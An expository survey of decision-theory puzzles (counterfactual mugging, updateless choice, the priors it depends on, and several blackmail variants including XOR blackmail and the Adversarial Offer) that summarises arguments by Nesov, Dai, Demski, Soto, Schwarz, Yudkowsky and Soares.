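Drescher's book *Good and Real*, the source of the transparent boxes, contains a case much like Nesov's. Drescher argues that an agent who sees that the large box is empty should still leave the $1,000 behind. In July 2009, Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* listed Nesov's problem among those for which he had no general theory. Wei Dai offered one the next month in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, but credited Nesov with the idea of solving the problem by not updating.

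Dai treats the agent as a computer program whose input is everything it remembers and perceives, and whose output is what it does. The agent also has a list of possible worlds, each described as a larger program. For each possible output, it works out how those larger programs would run if its own code returned that output on its current input, and it picks the output with the highest expected utility. It never sets a world's probability to zero because of what it sees. Most worlds that don't match its input don't affect its choice, because nothing in them depends on what it does with that input. The exceptions are worlds that contain a predictor of the agent's code.

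In Dai's model of Nesov's case, the agent starts with $100. If it pays, it ends up with nothing if it loses the toss and $10,100 if it wins, an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it has $100 either way. The difference is again $4,950.

An agent like this can still learn from experience. In another of Dai's examples, someone draws balls from an urn containing five red and five white ones, and before each draw the agent must give the probability that the ball will be red. The program that scores best on average gives the share of red balls among those left in the urn, which is 1/2 at first, 4/9 if the first ball is red, and 3/8 if the second is red too. Bayes' rule would give the same answers, but the agent reaches them by choosing the best policy for all possible sequences of draws.

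Yudkowsky thought that Dai might have solved the problem, but he found the implications startling. He imagined a fair coin toss. On tails, you wake up in a red room. On heads, one copy of you wakes up in a red room and a vast number of others wake up in green rooms. An updateless agent that sees red bets as if heads and tails were still equally likely, because there is one bettor in a red room whichever way the coin lands. Yet seeing red seems to make tails almost certain, since on heads you would probably have seen green.

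Yudkowsky saw two ways to interpret this. The agent may be giving up on drawing conclusions from its own place among observers, or it may be accepting the *self-indication assumption*, under which a possibility gains weight in proportion to the number of observers it contains. In that case, the extra copies make heads more likely by exactly as much as seeing red makes it less likely.

### Whether refusing is a mistake

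Nesov ended his post by asking whether giving up the $100 is "an example of winning". People who would refuse accept the calculation that gives $4,950, but deny that it still matters. The agent would have benefited from committing to pay before the toss, but it didn't commit, and it now knows it won't get the $10,000. They also note that in Newcomb's problem, an agent that acts as though it had committed to taking one box usually gets a million dollars, whereas here the agent keeps its $100 by acting as though it had never committed.

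People who would pay ask the agent to imagine that the coin had landed heads. The predictor tells the agent that she would have given it $10,000, but she predicted that it would refuse to pay her on tails. They argue that the agent would then surely wish it were the kind that pays. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* concludes that if you want to be the sort of person who does X when Y happens, you had better do X when Y happens. Another replies that the coin has already landed, so paying can't make the $10,000 any more likely.

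The argument from commitment is stronger when it concerns the choice of a decision theory. If an EDT agent asks which theory will pick the best act in each later situation, given what it will know by then, it will choose EDT, which already uses that standard. If it asks which theory has the highest expected value now, before any coin toss, it will choose one that tells it to pay. Defenders of paying think the second question is the right one, since the agent is choosing its theory now. This seems convincing for games that haven't begun. But Nesov's agent learns of the game only after losing, and an agent that had no theory about such cases beforehand can fairly ask why it should act as though it had.

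For an updateful agent, it is rational to plan to pay but irrational to carry out the plan. This violates dynamic consistency as the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defines it in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*. A commenter on Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) points out that sophisticated agents complicate this charge, because they foresee that they will refuse and so never make a plan to pay that they later abandon. Another commenter answers that such an agent still fails to endorse its own way of choosing, because before the toss it would, if it could, turn itself into an agent that pays.

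The two sides may be answering different questions. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that theories such as functional decision theory are about which commitments to have, and proposes calling the subject "commitment theory". On that reading, an agent can be right to want a commitment to pay and also right to refuse if it has no such commitment. This does little to resolve the disagreement if, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue, an agent should act as though it had made any commitment it would be right to make.

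A reader of Nesov's post tried to make paying look ordinary with an example about a lottery. Two $100 tickets are left, and one of them will win $10,000. You are out, so your friend Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Bob asks for his $100. Some readers thought you clearly owe him the money, even though the ticket is now worthless. Others noted that Bob is your friend and you may want him to do the same again. It is also unclear whether Bob would have kept a winning ticket because he expected you not to repay him for a losing one. The predictor's game involves no friendship or future dealings, so intuitions about Bob don't easily carry over to it.

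### A gain that goes to somebody else

In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Abram Demski separates cases by who receives the gain. He calls a case "all-upside" if the agent making the decision is the one who benefits from choosing updatelessly. His example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor and can work out what she has predicted. An agent that acts on this knowledge will take both boxes and find box B empty, while one that ignores it and takes only box B will get the million. The farmer's case seems to be all-upside too, since her disposition to pay is the reason her barn is full.

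Demski calls counterfactual mugging "mixed-upside". The $10,000 goes to a possible self that the agent no longer believes is real when it decides whether to pay. Among agents who see tails, those who pay always end up $100 poorer than those who refuse, however good the predictor is.

A commenter objects that in both kinds of case the gain goes to a different possible self. He thinks the mugging differs because the agent facing the request exists whatever it decides, whereas a farmer who would keep the money will hardly ever find herself with a full barn. Demski accepts this and restates his distinction in terms of commitments. An all-upside commitment is definitely an improvement because of the possibilities it rules out, while a mixed-upside commitment is a gamble.

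Whether the gamble is a good one depends on the agent's *prior*, the probabilities it held before it observed anything. If h is the prior probability of heads, paying is worth

h × $10,000 − (1 − h) × $100

which is positive only if h is above about 1%. An agent that has seen tails and updated puts h at zero.

In another version of the game, the predictor asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had it landed the other way. Payers make $9,900 every time and refusers make nothing. An EDT agent that knows it would act the same way on both sides would pay for its own sake, because paying is evidence that it will receive the $10,000. It could still refuse in Nesov's game. The new version therefore supports paying only when the payer stands to gain, though some people take it as evidence that caring about one's counterfactual selves is rational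 in general.

### Which beliefs to start from

The calculation that favours paying uses a probability of 0.5, and *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) examines where that number comes from. Nesov's agent learns in the same conversation that there is a coin and how it landed, so it may never have thought the coin was equally likely to land either way. An updateless agent has to reconstruct the beliefs it would have had at some earlier point, and those beliefs depend on how far back it goes.

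One of Nesov's commenters illustrates the difficulty by adding a second predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay the original predictor. An agent meets No-mega with probability p and otherwise plays Nesov's game. A policy of paying is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is better only if p is below about 33%.

Another commenter replies that No-mega is no longer a serious possibility once the agent has met the original predictor. An updateless agent can't use this reply so easily, since it isn't supposed to discard No-mega because of whom it has met. It can argue that even before the meeting, a world with only the original predictor was more likely than one in which No-mega was also watching, but someone with a different prior could reject that claim.

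The agent's prior must also include the chance that the requester is honest, because anyone can claim to have tossed a coin. Suppose the agent can't tell real predictors from frauds. For each genuine request for $100, there is on average one toss that pays the agent $10,000, so a policy of paying gains money on average if more than 1 request in 100 is genuine. If exactly 2 in 100 are genuine, an updateful agent would pay no one, while an updateless agent would consider it a good policy to pay everyone, giving frauds $9,800 for every $200 it gave real predictors.

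### Serving a world that does not exist

Demski's Lizard World is a more extreme example of the problem with priors. An agent starts out thinking it is equally likely to be on Earth or in a world run by lizards. The lizards admire updateful choice and richly reward agents whose policy is to choose that way everywhere, including on Earth. Even after the agent learns that it is on Earth, it refuses to pay in counterfactual muggings, because refusing was part of the policy that would have earned the lizards' reward.

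Suppose that the reward is worth $20,000 and that the agent expects to play Nesov's game once if it is on Earth. By its prior, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $4,950 = $2,475, and a policy of refusing is worth 0.5 × $20,000 = $10,000. If the lizards offered a reward worth $1 billion, refusing would be the better policy even if their prior probability were only about 1 in 200,000.

Here the agent only misses a gain, but someone on Earth could exploit the same flaw for money. If the lizards instead rewarded agents whose policy on Earth was to give $100 to any stranger in a green hat, an updateless agent would keep paying even after it learned that there were no lizards. Anyone who knew about its prior could put on a green hat and collect $100, without needing to predict anything. An updateful agent would stop paying as soon as it knew where it was.

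Someone who would pay Nesov's predictor can't dismiss the lizards merely because they don't exist, since the world where the coin landed heads doesn't exist either. The defender has to say that 0.5 was a reasonable starting probability for heads but not for the lizards.

A reader of Demski's example asked whether only updateless agents have this problem, since an ordinary agent might avoid apples all its life in the belief that a god will reward it after death. Demski answers that updateless agents have both problems. An updateful agent can be misled by a strange hypothesis that still fits its observations, but it drops one that they have ruled out. An updateless agent can keep acting on either kind. Another reader suggested that for every lizard that rewards a policy, another may punish it, so that they cancel out. Demski concedes that he overstated how often the problem would arise, but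 thinks it unlikely that everything cancels.

Choosing the prior carefully doesn't easily remove the problem. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about a world its designer didn't foresee, and a broad prior gives some weight to many strange worlds. Those worlds matter less to an updateful agent as evidence builds up. An updateless agent also changes what it does in response to evidence, as with the urn, but it always uses the prior weight of each world when it compares policies.

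### When the coin is a fact of mathematics

The predictor can also replace the coin with something the agent could calculate. In Soto's version, the agent pays or receives money depending on whether the trillionth digit of pi is even or odd. Before anyone computes the digit, the agent might give each answer a probability of one half, which makes paying look as attractive as it did with a coin. But only one answer was ever possible, and the agent can find it just by thinking. For an agent that wants to keep to the paying policy, a long calculation carries the same risk as looking at the coin.

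The agent could choose its policy early, before it has done much thinking, and use what it works out later only as that policy directs. Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, shows that such an agent pays if the digit is too hard to compute before it chooses the policy. To handle easier questions too, it has to choose even earlier, when it understands less. Demski says it then has to "accept crazier possibilities", and he has no principled way to decide when it should choose.

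In the discussion of *Two Types of Updatelessness*, he gives an example in which the coin is the question of whether some very large number is prime. Checking for small factors rules out most numbers, and quick tests settle many others. An agent must decide how many of these tests to apply before it treats the question as an even bet, and the problem doesn't specify where to stop.

If the agent stops too soon, it will accept terrible bets. A predictor might announce that she would have paid a fortune if the second prime number were 4. An agent ignorant enough to find this plausible would pay her, and she could search for more false statements to use in the same way. Demski thinks some counterfactual muggings are bad deals. To guard against a rigged question, Soto has the agent name a random number before it knows what the game is. That number determines which digit the predictor will use.

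A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* tried to prove that paying is correct when the coin's value is hard enough to compute. In his model, the agent can find short proofs and the predictor medium-length ones, but only a long proof reveals the coin's value. The agent does pay, but for a poor reason. It can prove what happens if it pays but not if it refuses, because for all it knows there is a medium-length proof of how the coin came out. The predictor might then reward every agent, including those that refuse. An agent too weak to compute the coin's value also can't prove that the value is hard to compute. Demski replies that it could still make a good guess from experience with similar problems.

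A commenter on Soto's post would treat observation and calculation differently. His agent ignores how a physical coin landed but uses everything it can work out, so it never has a reason to avoid thinking. It will refuse to pay when the toss is replaced by a digit of pi, and he accepts that loss because he doubts that such cases are common. Soto doubts that observation and calculation can be separated so clearly. He adds that other agents may not limit themselves in the same way, and could gain an advantage over one that does.

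### Letting the agent correct its prior

*Open-minded updatelessness* is an attempt to keep the benefits of updateless choice without binding the agent to a foolish prior. The agent may revise its prior if it discovers a possibility it had not considered, or if reflection changes its view of what prior is reasonable. It then follows the policy that is best by the revised prior. It may lower the probability of the lizards because it realises that one half was never reasonable, but not because it finds itself on Earth. The agent in Nesov's game keeps paying, because reflection gives it no reason to change the probability it assigned to a fair coin.

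Demski defends the idea with the example of someone who wants to build an agent that acts on her own prior. She has narrowed her prior down to two candidates but can't tell which is right, and using the wrong one would lead to disaster. She would surely want the agent to find out which prior is hers and then use it, rather than remain permanently undecided between the two. Demski thinks people are in a similar position with respect to themselves, since nobody knows exactly which prior they ought to have.

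Demski is also moved by a version of the mugging in which the predictor returns every week to ask for another $100 because the same coin once landed tails. She would have paid $10,000 a week if it had landed heads. An updateless agent keeps paying forever. After two years it has given her more than $10,000, and many people who would have paid once will feel foolish by then. Some of his readers did not, because they saw no difference between this and a single mugging with higher stakes, and the expected values support them.

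Demski considers letting the agent's beliefs lag behind its evidence. At time t, it would choose the best policy according to P_f(t), the beliefs it held at an earlier time f(t), where f(t) grows without limit. With no lag, f(t) = t and the agent is updateful. If f grows slowly, the agent pays while the toss is recent and stops once the result has entered the beliefs it uses. It would also eventually stop serving the lizards. However, an agent that looks far enough ahead would still want to commit itself to paying for longer than it will.

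In another of his sketches, the two sides of the coin bargain with each other. An agent has $500 and will receive five requests for $100, all based on one toss. If it agrees k times, it ends up with $500 − $100k on tails and $500 + $10,000k on heads. Maximising the average would mean agreeing all five times and having nothing left on tails. Demski instead maximises the product of the two amounts, a standard way of modelling a bargain:

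| Times the agent pays | Left on tails | Left on heads | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $400 | $10,500 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $300 | $20,500 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $200 | $30,500 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $100 | $40,500 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $0 | $50,500 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then refuses. This fits the intuition that one should pay for a while but not forever, though Demski admits the reasoning behind it is loose. The tails side gets nothing from the bargain, so it is unclear why that side would agree to pay even once.

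### Soto's case that the trade-off remains

Soto argues that no repair of this kind can remove the underlying conflict. If an agent lets its later choices depend on a piece of information, it can respond better to the world it is in, but others can predict its response and take advantage of it. If its choices don't depend on that information, the agent is safe from that kind of manipulation but may act on a mistake.

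Soto argues that an agent can't avoid the problem by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use, because the same problem arises in that decision. If the agent's way of deciding depends on those facts, a predictor can exploit that dependence, and if it doesn't, the agent has in effect ignored them. On his account, open-minded updatelessness is a search for partial commitments that look good by our present beliefs, and it doesn't remove the trade-off.

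He illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two players each choose whether to be aggressive or to yield. Suppose a player gets 10 for being aggressive when the other yields, nothing for yielding to an aggressive player, and −50 if both are aggressive. A player who waits to see what the other does will yield to aggression, so an opponent who knows this will be aggressive, and the waiting player gets nothing. A player who commits to aggression without looking expects to do better if her prior gives the other a more than 5/6 chance of yielding. But if both players start with that belief, both commit and each loses 50. They would have avoided this if either had been willing to learn something about the other first.

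In a comment on Soto's post, Yudkowsky rejects the idea that an updateless agent is afraid to learn. He says such an agent can look at anything, because it responds to each new fact as its past self would have wanted. Soto agrees that it can look, but questions whether its past self was right about which responses to allow. That self had to decide from a prior, and agents with different priors will decide differently.

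Soto's argument is persuasive against any rule that claims to work whatever the agent's prior. It doesn't show that the conflict is severe in most situations, and Soto thinks agents may be able to recognise large areas of knowledge that are safe to use. An agent could also avoid the conflict if it knew exactly when each fact would be useful, though agents rarely know this. For example, if the trillionth digit of pi could help an agent only on a quiz show, the agent could compute the digit when the host asked, give the answer and then forget it, so that it wouldn't know it in any later mugging.

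## Blackmail aimed at those who will pay

Blackmailers look for victims who will give way under pressure, like the player in Chicken who waits to see what the other does. In an example from Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Stormy has found out about Donald's indiscretion. If she demands hush money, Donald can pay or expose her as a blackmailer, but exposing her also makes his indiscretion public, so both of them suffer.

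Suppose exposure would cost each of them $1,000,000 and the blackmailer demands $1,000, the amounts Yudkowsky and Soares use in a similar case.

| What happens | Blackmailer | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| She makes no threat | $0 | $0 |
| She threatens, and he pays | +$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| She threatens, and he refuses | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000,000 |

We can solve such a game by starting with the last choice. Once the threat has arrived, an EDT or CDT agent pays $1,000 to avoid losing $1,000,000. A blackmailer who foresees this expects to gain $1,000, so she makes the threat. If she foresaw a refusal, she would expect to lose $1,000,000 and would not make it. An agent who would pay therefore loses $1,000 that an agent who would refuse keeps.

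The game has another equilibrium, in which he plans to refuse and she never threatens him. Neither could gain by changing plans while the other's plan stayed the same. Game theorists usually set this equilibrium aside because he would have no reason to refuse if she did threaten him. They are judging each choice at the point where it comes up, as an updateful agent does.

The blackmailer's threat has to pass the same test. In many cases the victim's refusal exposes nobody, and the blackmailer must publish the secret herself. If that would cost her $1,000,000, she has no reason to do it once he has refused, and a victim who sees this can ignore her. She needs to take the last choice out of her own hands. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, she writes a program that will publish the secret unless the victim pays within 24 hours, and she can't stop it once it is running. The threat is now credible,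 but it is also dangerous to her. If q is the probability that the victim will pay, starting the program is worth

q × $1,000 − (1 − q) × $1,000,000

which is positive only if q is above about 99.9%.

Victims can also commit themselves to refusing, and Yudkowsky and Soares point out that EDT and CDT agents would both pay for a binding commitment to do so. An agent that was sure to meet this blackmailer would pay up to $1,000 for one. A blackmailer needs only a secret and a good forecast to make money from the agent, whereas Newcomb's predictor has to put up a million dollars before anyone can.

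### An agent that could rewrite itself

An artificial agent might protect itself by changing its own code. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes a wealthy AI system and a researcher who can predict what it will do by studying its code. She has a computer virus that would cost each of them $150 million, and once it is released, it can be stopped only if the agent pays $100 million. She is cautious and will release it only if she is confident that the agent will pay. A CDT agent would pay. But if it knew that she was about to steal its code, it would first pay for the chance to commit itself to refusing, because the commitment would change what she found in the code.

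In the *Retro Blackmail* problem, the blackmailer already has a copy of the agent's original code. The agent can rewrite itself before she decides whether to release the virus. She knows this and allows for it in her forecast, but she works only from the old copy. If she concludes that an agent with that code would rewrite itself to refuse to pay, she will not release the virus.

A CDT agent still sees no reason to rewrite itself. The researcher's forecast depends on code she already holds, which the agent can't now change. If she has concluded that the agent will rewrite itself, she won't release the virus, and the agent loses nothing whether or not it rewrites itself. If she has concluded that it won't, she will release the virus. An agent that can still pay will then lose $100 million, while one that has committed to refusing will lose $150 million. On this reasoning, the rewrite can't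 help and may cost the agent $50 million. The researcher can follow the same argument, so she releases the virus and collects her money.

The agent might even pay to stay vulnerable. If it assigns probability r to her having predicted that it would not rewrite itself, it expects rewriting to cost it r × $50 million. Soares and Fallenstein note that r could consistently be 1, in which case the agent would pay $49 million to stop someone from installing the protection. Including the $100 million ransom, it would have spent $149 million to avoid $150 million of damage.

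Acting earlier doesn't help, because the original code has existed for as long as the agent has. A CDT agent that can rewrite itself will prepare for predictors who haven't studied it yet, but not for those who already have the information they need. Anyone with an old copy of its code can therefore present it with a problem that began in its past.

The trap depends on the researcher not checking the agent's current code. If she were going to check, a CDT agent would immediately prevent the attack by rewriting its code, so she has a reason to make sure she can't check.

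Soares and Fallenstein say that an updateless version of CDT would still pay even though it chooses a whole policy, because it too treats the forecast from the old code as beyond its influence. An EDT agent would rewrite itself if it could do so before learning of an attack, because rewriting is evidence that the researcher foresaw the rewrite. Soares and Fallenstein want the agent to treat its choice as the output of an algorithm that the researcher is also working through, so that a different choice would mean a different forecast. They admit that nobody has a satisfactory formal account of how to reason about an algorithm returning an output that it doesn't return.

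### A truthful letter about termites

EDT agents are open to a kind of blackmail that contains no threat at all. It is called *XOR blackmail*, after the logician's term for "exactly one of two". In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true. She then writes to the agent, but only if exactly one of these statements holds:

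- The house is sound, and the agent will pay her $1,000 on receiving the letter.
- The house has termites, and the agent will not pay.

The letter explains this rule, and the agent knows that it is true. If p is the probability of termites and the predictor never errs, there are four possibilities:

| Agent's policy | Termites (probability p) | Sound house (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on receiving the letter | No letter; loses $1,000,000 | Letter; loses $1,000 |
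| Refuse | Letter; loses $1,000,000 | No letter; loses nothing |

The expected losses are therefore

Payer: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000

Refuser: p × $1,000,000

and the payer expects to lose $1,000 × (1 − p) more. She gets nothing for it, since payers have termites exactly as often as refusers.

In the original version, by Soares and Fallenstein, an agent that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the blackmailer demands $100 million by letter. An agent that would pay has an expected loss of $100.2 million, compared with $0.6 million for one that would refuse. Blackmail of this kind is most profitable when the bad news is unlikely, because payers get the letter only when there is no bad news.

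With the letter in her hand, an EDT agent compares

E(U | pay, letter) = −$1,000

E(U | refuse, letter) = −$1,000,000

and pays. She would pay any amount below $1,000,000. A CDT agent reasons that the house either has termites or doesn't, and that paying won't change which. If he thinks termites have probability q after reading the letter, he expects to lose q × $1,000,000 if he refuses and $1,000 more if he pays. He refuses even if he knows himself well enough to infer from the letter that he has termites.

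The EDT agent goes wrong only after the letter arrives. Before then, her policy gives her no evidence about whether she has termites, so if she could choose a policy at that point, she would choose to refuse. She would pay up to $1,000 × (1 − p) to bind herself to that policy. If she couldn't bind herself, she would be better off leaving the envelope sealed, much as she paid to keep box B closed.

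Among people who receive the letter, payers lose $1,000 and refusers lose $1,000,000, because the payers' houses are sound and the refusers' houses have termites. The payers' houses would have been sound even if they hadn't paid. An evidentialist might point to the difference in losses, but that comparison leaves out payers with termites and refusers with sound houses, who don't get the letter.

Soares discusses the problem with an anonymous correspondent in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), a dialogue about *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), which defends functional decision theory. The correspondent accepts that refusing is the best strategy at the start but thinks that paying is best once the letter is certain to arrive, because a payer who receives it can't have termites. Soares replies that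 the agent's choice determines only whether the letter comes when her house is sound or when it has termites. If she pays, she spends $1,000 to get the letter when her house is sound, which does her no good.

The correspondent also suspects that perfect prediction makes the problem contradictory. Soares thinks the blackmail would work with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, or even 51% if termites cost enough more than the demand. For example, suppose there is a 50% chance of termites and the predictor is equally likely to err about payers and refusers. With 51% accuracy, the probability of termites given the letter is 49% if the agent pays and 51% if she refuses. An EDT agent values that difference at $20,000, which is more than the demand.

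Soares attributes the weakness to other people's ability to steer an EDT agent by telling her things about herself. Suppose she can take either $1 or $100, and there is a minute chance that a cosmic ray will reverse her choice and put her in the hospital at a cost of $1,000. If she believes that she takes the $100 only when a ray has hit her, she takes the $1, and the belief stays true. A CDT agent with the same belief would take the $100, which would make the belief false.

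Isaacs and Levinstein accept XOR blackmail as further evidence that EDT favours good news over good results. They think their own example, the flashing red light, is stronger because it needs no exotic predictor and John, the agent in it, tampers with the signal directly.

### Two defences of EDT

Evidentialists developed the tickle and ratification defences for problems like the *smoking lesion*. In this imaginary case, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. An EDT agent who enjoys smoking may quit because smoking would be a sign of the lesion, even though quitting doesn't remove it.

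The tickle defence applies here much as it did to Newcomb's problem. The agent's craving is already evidence of the lesion, and once she has taken it into account, smoking tells her nothing more:

P(lesion | smoke, craving) = P(lesion | refrain, craving)

She may as well smoke. The online essay *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* applies this reasoning to a practical case, a job candidate whose shy manner has already put off an interviewer. Bold people tend to make better impressions, but acting boldly just to benefit from that correlation won't undo the impression she has already made.

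The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's ratification defence asks whether a choice would still look best to an agent who had decided on it. An act a is ratifiable if, for every alternative b,

E(U | a, decided on a) ≥ E(U | b, decided on a)

Deciding to refrain is evidence that the agent has no lesion, in which case she could smoke safely, so refraining is not ratifiable. Smoking is ratifiable because once she has decided to smoke, she has nothing to gain by stopping.

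Neither defence stops an EDT agent from paying the termite blackmailer. The letter is true however well she knows her own inclinations, so paying still implies that the house is sound and refusing still implies that it has termites. According to Casper, the defences fail when the correlation between the bad choice and the good outcome is perfect.

Paying is also ratifiable. An agent who has decided to pay may consider changing her mind, but the predictor would have foreseen that too, so refusing would still mean termites. If she had decided to refuse, she would expect termites, and paying would look like a way out. Yudkowsky and Soares say the only way to stop her from paying is to make her certain that she won't, so that she has no probabilities conditional on paying. They add, citing Joyce, that a theory can't be called the right guide to choice if it works only after someone else has found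 the best act and convinced the agent that she will do it.

This answer is less secure if the predictor can be wrong. Suppose the predictor bases her forecasts on inclinations that the agent can feel, and errs when people act against them. An agent who noticed her own inclination would then know roughly what the predictor had forecast, so paying would tell her little more about whether there are termites. She could use this tickle defence to keep her money. Tickle defences clearly fail against an infallible blackmailer, but they might work better against a real one.

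More general doubts about both defences long predate XOR blackmail. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan, 2023) cites work by Lewis and Skyrms from the early 1980s as arguing that such attempts to reconcile EDT with CDT fail. The philosopher Simon Huttegger has since developed a new attempt to reconcile the two.

### When refusing is a bad policy

Refusing to pay termite blackmail is right however unreliable the predictor is, because the money never prevents any damage. With an ordinary threat it does, so the best policy depends on how often refusers receive threats anyway. Suppose payers receive a threat with probability a and refusers with probability e. If the demand is D and the damage is H, a policy of paying costs a × D on average and a policy of refusing costs e × H. Refusing is better only if

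e / a < D / H

| Demand | Damage | Refusing is better if refusers receive threats |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1,000,000 | Less than a millionth as often as payers |
| $1,000 | $1,000,000 | Less than a thousandth as often |
| $100 million | $150 million | Less than two-thirds as often |

If a blackmailer misjudges 1% of payers and 1% of refusers, a policy of paying her $1,000 demand costs an average of $990, compared with $10,000 for a policy of refusing, so an updateless agent would pay. If she threatens people without trying to predict them, a policy of refusing doesn't make a threat less likely, and updateful and updateless agents both pay whenever the demand is less than the damage.

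Schwarz uses a tiny demand to make refusal look absurd. A blackmailer wants $1 to keep a secret that would ruin you if it came out. She is extremely reliable, but not infallible, at predicting who will pay. You are certain that you will never be in such a situation again, so refusing can't deter anyone. Schwarz says you should obviously pay, even though the blackmailer would probably have left you alone if you were the kind of person who refuses.

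A commenter objects that functional decision theory also recommends paying if the demand is small enough and the blackmailer sometimes threatens people whatever she expects them to do. Schwarz accepts this but replies that the disagreement returns if the blackmailer is reliable enough. By the calculation above, if avoiding ruin is worth $1,000,000, she would have to threaten refusers less than a millionth as often as payers. His example is therefore evidence against a rule of never paying, but against updateless choice only if the blackmailer is almost never wrong.

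### Commitments on both sides

If agents pay blackmailers who threaten everyone, a blackmailer may gain by committing herself to threaten everyone. Suppose she asks for $1,000 under threat of $1,000,000 in damage to each side. Some agents would refuse a blackmailer who chose her victims by prediction but would pay one who threatened people regardless. She can get money from them only if she makes the commitment and they find out about it. But a fraction t of agents may refuse whatever she does. Her commitment is then worth

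(1 − t) × $1,000 − t × $1,000,000

for each agent she threatens, so she loses money if more than about 1 in 1,000 are of this kind. With a demand of $100 million and damage of $150 million, she would still profit if almost 40% refused.

Each side wants the other to treat its commitment as a fact and adjust to it. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* points out that an agent who commits without regard to what the other side will do can't be confident the other side will be more accommodating. If both commit this way, they are again playing Soto's game of Chicken, and updateless choice doesn't settle who should yield.

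The essay considers a compromise that Yudkowsky proposed for agents who disagree about what is fair. An agent who thinks a fair deal would give each side 100 could also offer deals worth 98 to itself and 99 to the other, then 96 and 98, and so on. The other side does the same from its own idea of fairness, and the two may meet in between. Since each concession makes the other side slightly worse off too, neither gains by exaggerating what it thinks is fair. But an agent who expects the other to back down anyway may refuse to take part, because joining would assure the other side that the two will avoid the worst conflict, which might encourage it to demand more.

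According to the essay, agents following rival theories may not end up richer than CDT agents, because CDT agents can make commitments too. This is a good answer to ordinary blackmail, but not to Retro Blackmail.

### Refusing out of pride

Schwarz grants that someone known to refuse will face less blackmail, and that an engineer who wanted an agent to do well over its lifetime might take this into account. He still thinks paying is the rational choice for someone who has received the threat. On his view, an agent can benefit from being disposed to act irrationally.

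Readers of Schwarz's post discussed a reply from LessWrong that the person facing the threat may exist only in the blackmailer's imagination, as she works out what the real victim would do. If he refuses, he is probably imaginary, because she rarely threatens people who refuse. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. The LessWrong reply is more persuasive as a description of how the blackmailer predicts her victims' choices than as advice to someone who has already received the threat.

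Schwarz would rather change what the agent wants. If Donald were so proud that he would sooner ruin himself and Stormy than give in, refusing would be his best choice even after the threat arrived. Stormy could foresee this and would leave him alone. He could remain an updateful CDT agent without a contract or an advance plan. A commenter objects that this blurs the distinction between an agent's goals and its strategy for reaching them, and so removes the standard for comparing decision theories.

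Pride can also lose Donald money, because it makes him refuse no matter how the blackmailer chose her victim. If she threatened everyone, a proud Donald would refuse to pay even $1,000 and would lose $1,000,000. An updateless agent who cared only about money would pay her.

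## Paying today to avoid one's own choice tomorrow

A CDT agent keeps his $1,000 when the letter about termites arrives, because paying wouldn't change the state of his house. But ignoring what his own acts reveal can cost him money. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Adversarial Offer*, a seller offers two closed boxes, B1 and B2, for $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to take. If she expected him to take B1, only B2 contains money, and if she expected him to buy nothing, both do. The buyer knows all this, and both he and the seller think her prediction is 75% likely to be right.

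A buyer who takes a box finds it empty whenever she has predicted him correctly. On average he gets

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

and she makes 25 cents. An EDT agent does this sum before buying anything and walks away.

A CDT agent uses a different probability, since he can't affect what she did yesterday. Let p1, p2 and p0 be the probabilities he gives to her having predicted B1, B2 and no purchase, before he takes his own choice into account. Each box is full unless she predicted that he would take it, so

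P(B1 full) = p0 + p2

P(B2 full) = p0 + p1

These add up to 1 + p0, because p0, p1 and p2 themselves add up to 1. Two numbers whose sum is at least 1 can't both be below 1/2, so he must think that at least one box is 50% likely or more to be full. After he has paid for it, that box is worth at least

0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

to him. He therefore buys a box, whatever he believes about her prediction.

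Suppose he thinks there is a 50% chance that she predicted B1, a 30% chance that she predicted B2 and a 20% chance that she predicted no purchase. He then thinks B2 is 70% likely to be full, which makes it worth $2.10 to him, and he buys it for $1. He knows that she predicts B2 buyers correctly three times in four, so this purchase alone lowers his probability that B2 is full to 25%. The box is now worth 75 cents to him, the same as the seller's own estimate.

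### From an average loss to a certain one

To make the buyer's loss certain, the seller might try selling him a refund. Once he owns a box that he values at 75 cents, he will gladly return it for 90 cents, which leaves him 10 cents poorer with nothing to show for it. This works on a myopic buyer. A sophisticated buyer who knows about the refund foresees that he will use it. Buying a box then means throwing away 10 cents, so he doesn't buy one. (Demski's *Dutch-Booking CDT* avoids this difficulty by offering the second trade whether or not the agent accepts the first.)

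Oesterheld and Conitzer put the extra choice before the purchase instead. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and plans to offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that if he pays her 20 cents, she won't offer him the boxes. She doesn't try to predict whether he will pay, and he can't bind himself on Monday to do anything on Tuesday. He could refuse on both days and lose nothing. A sophisticated CDT agent pays the 20 cents, and would pay any amount below 25 cents.

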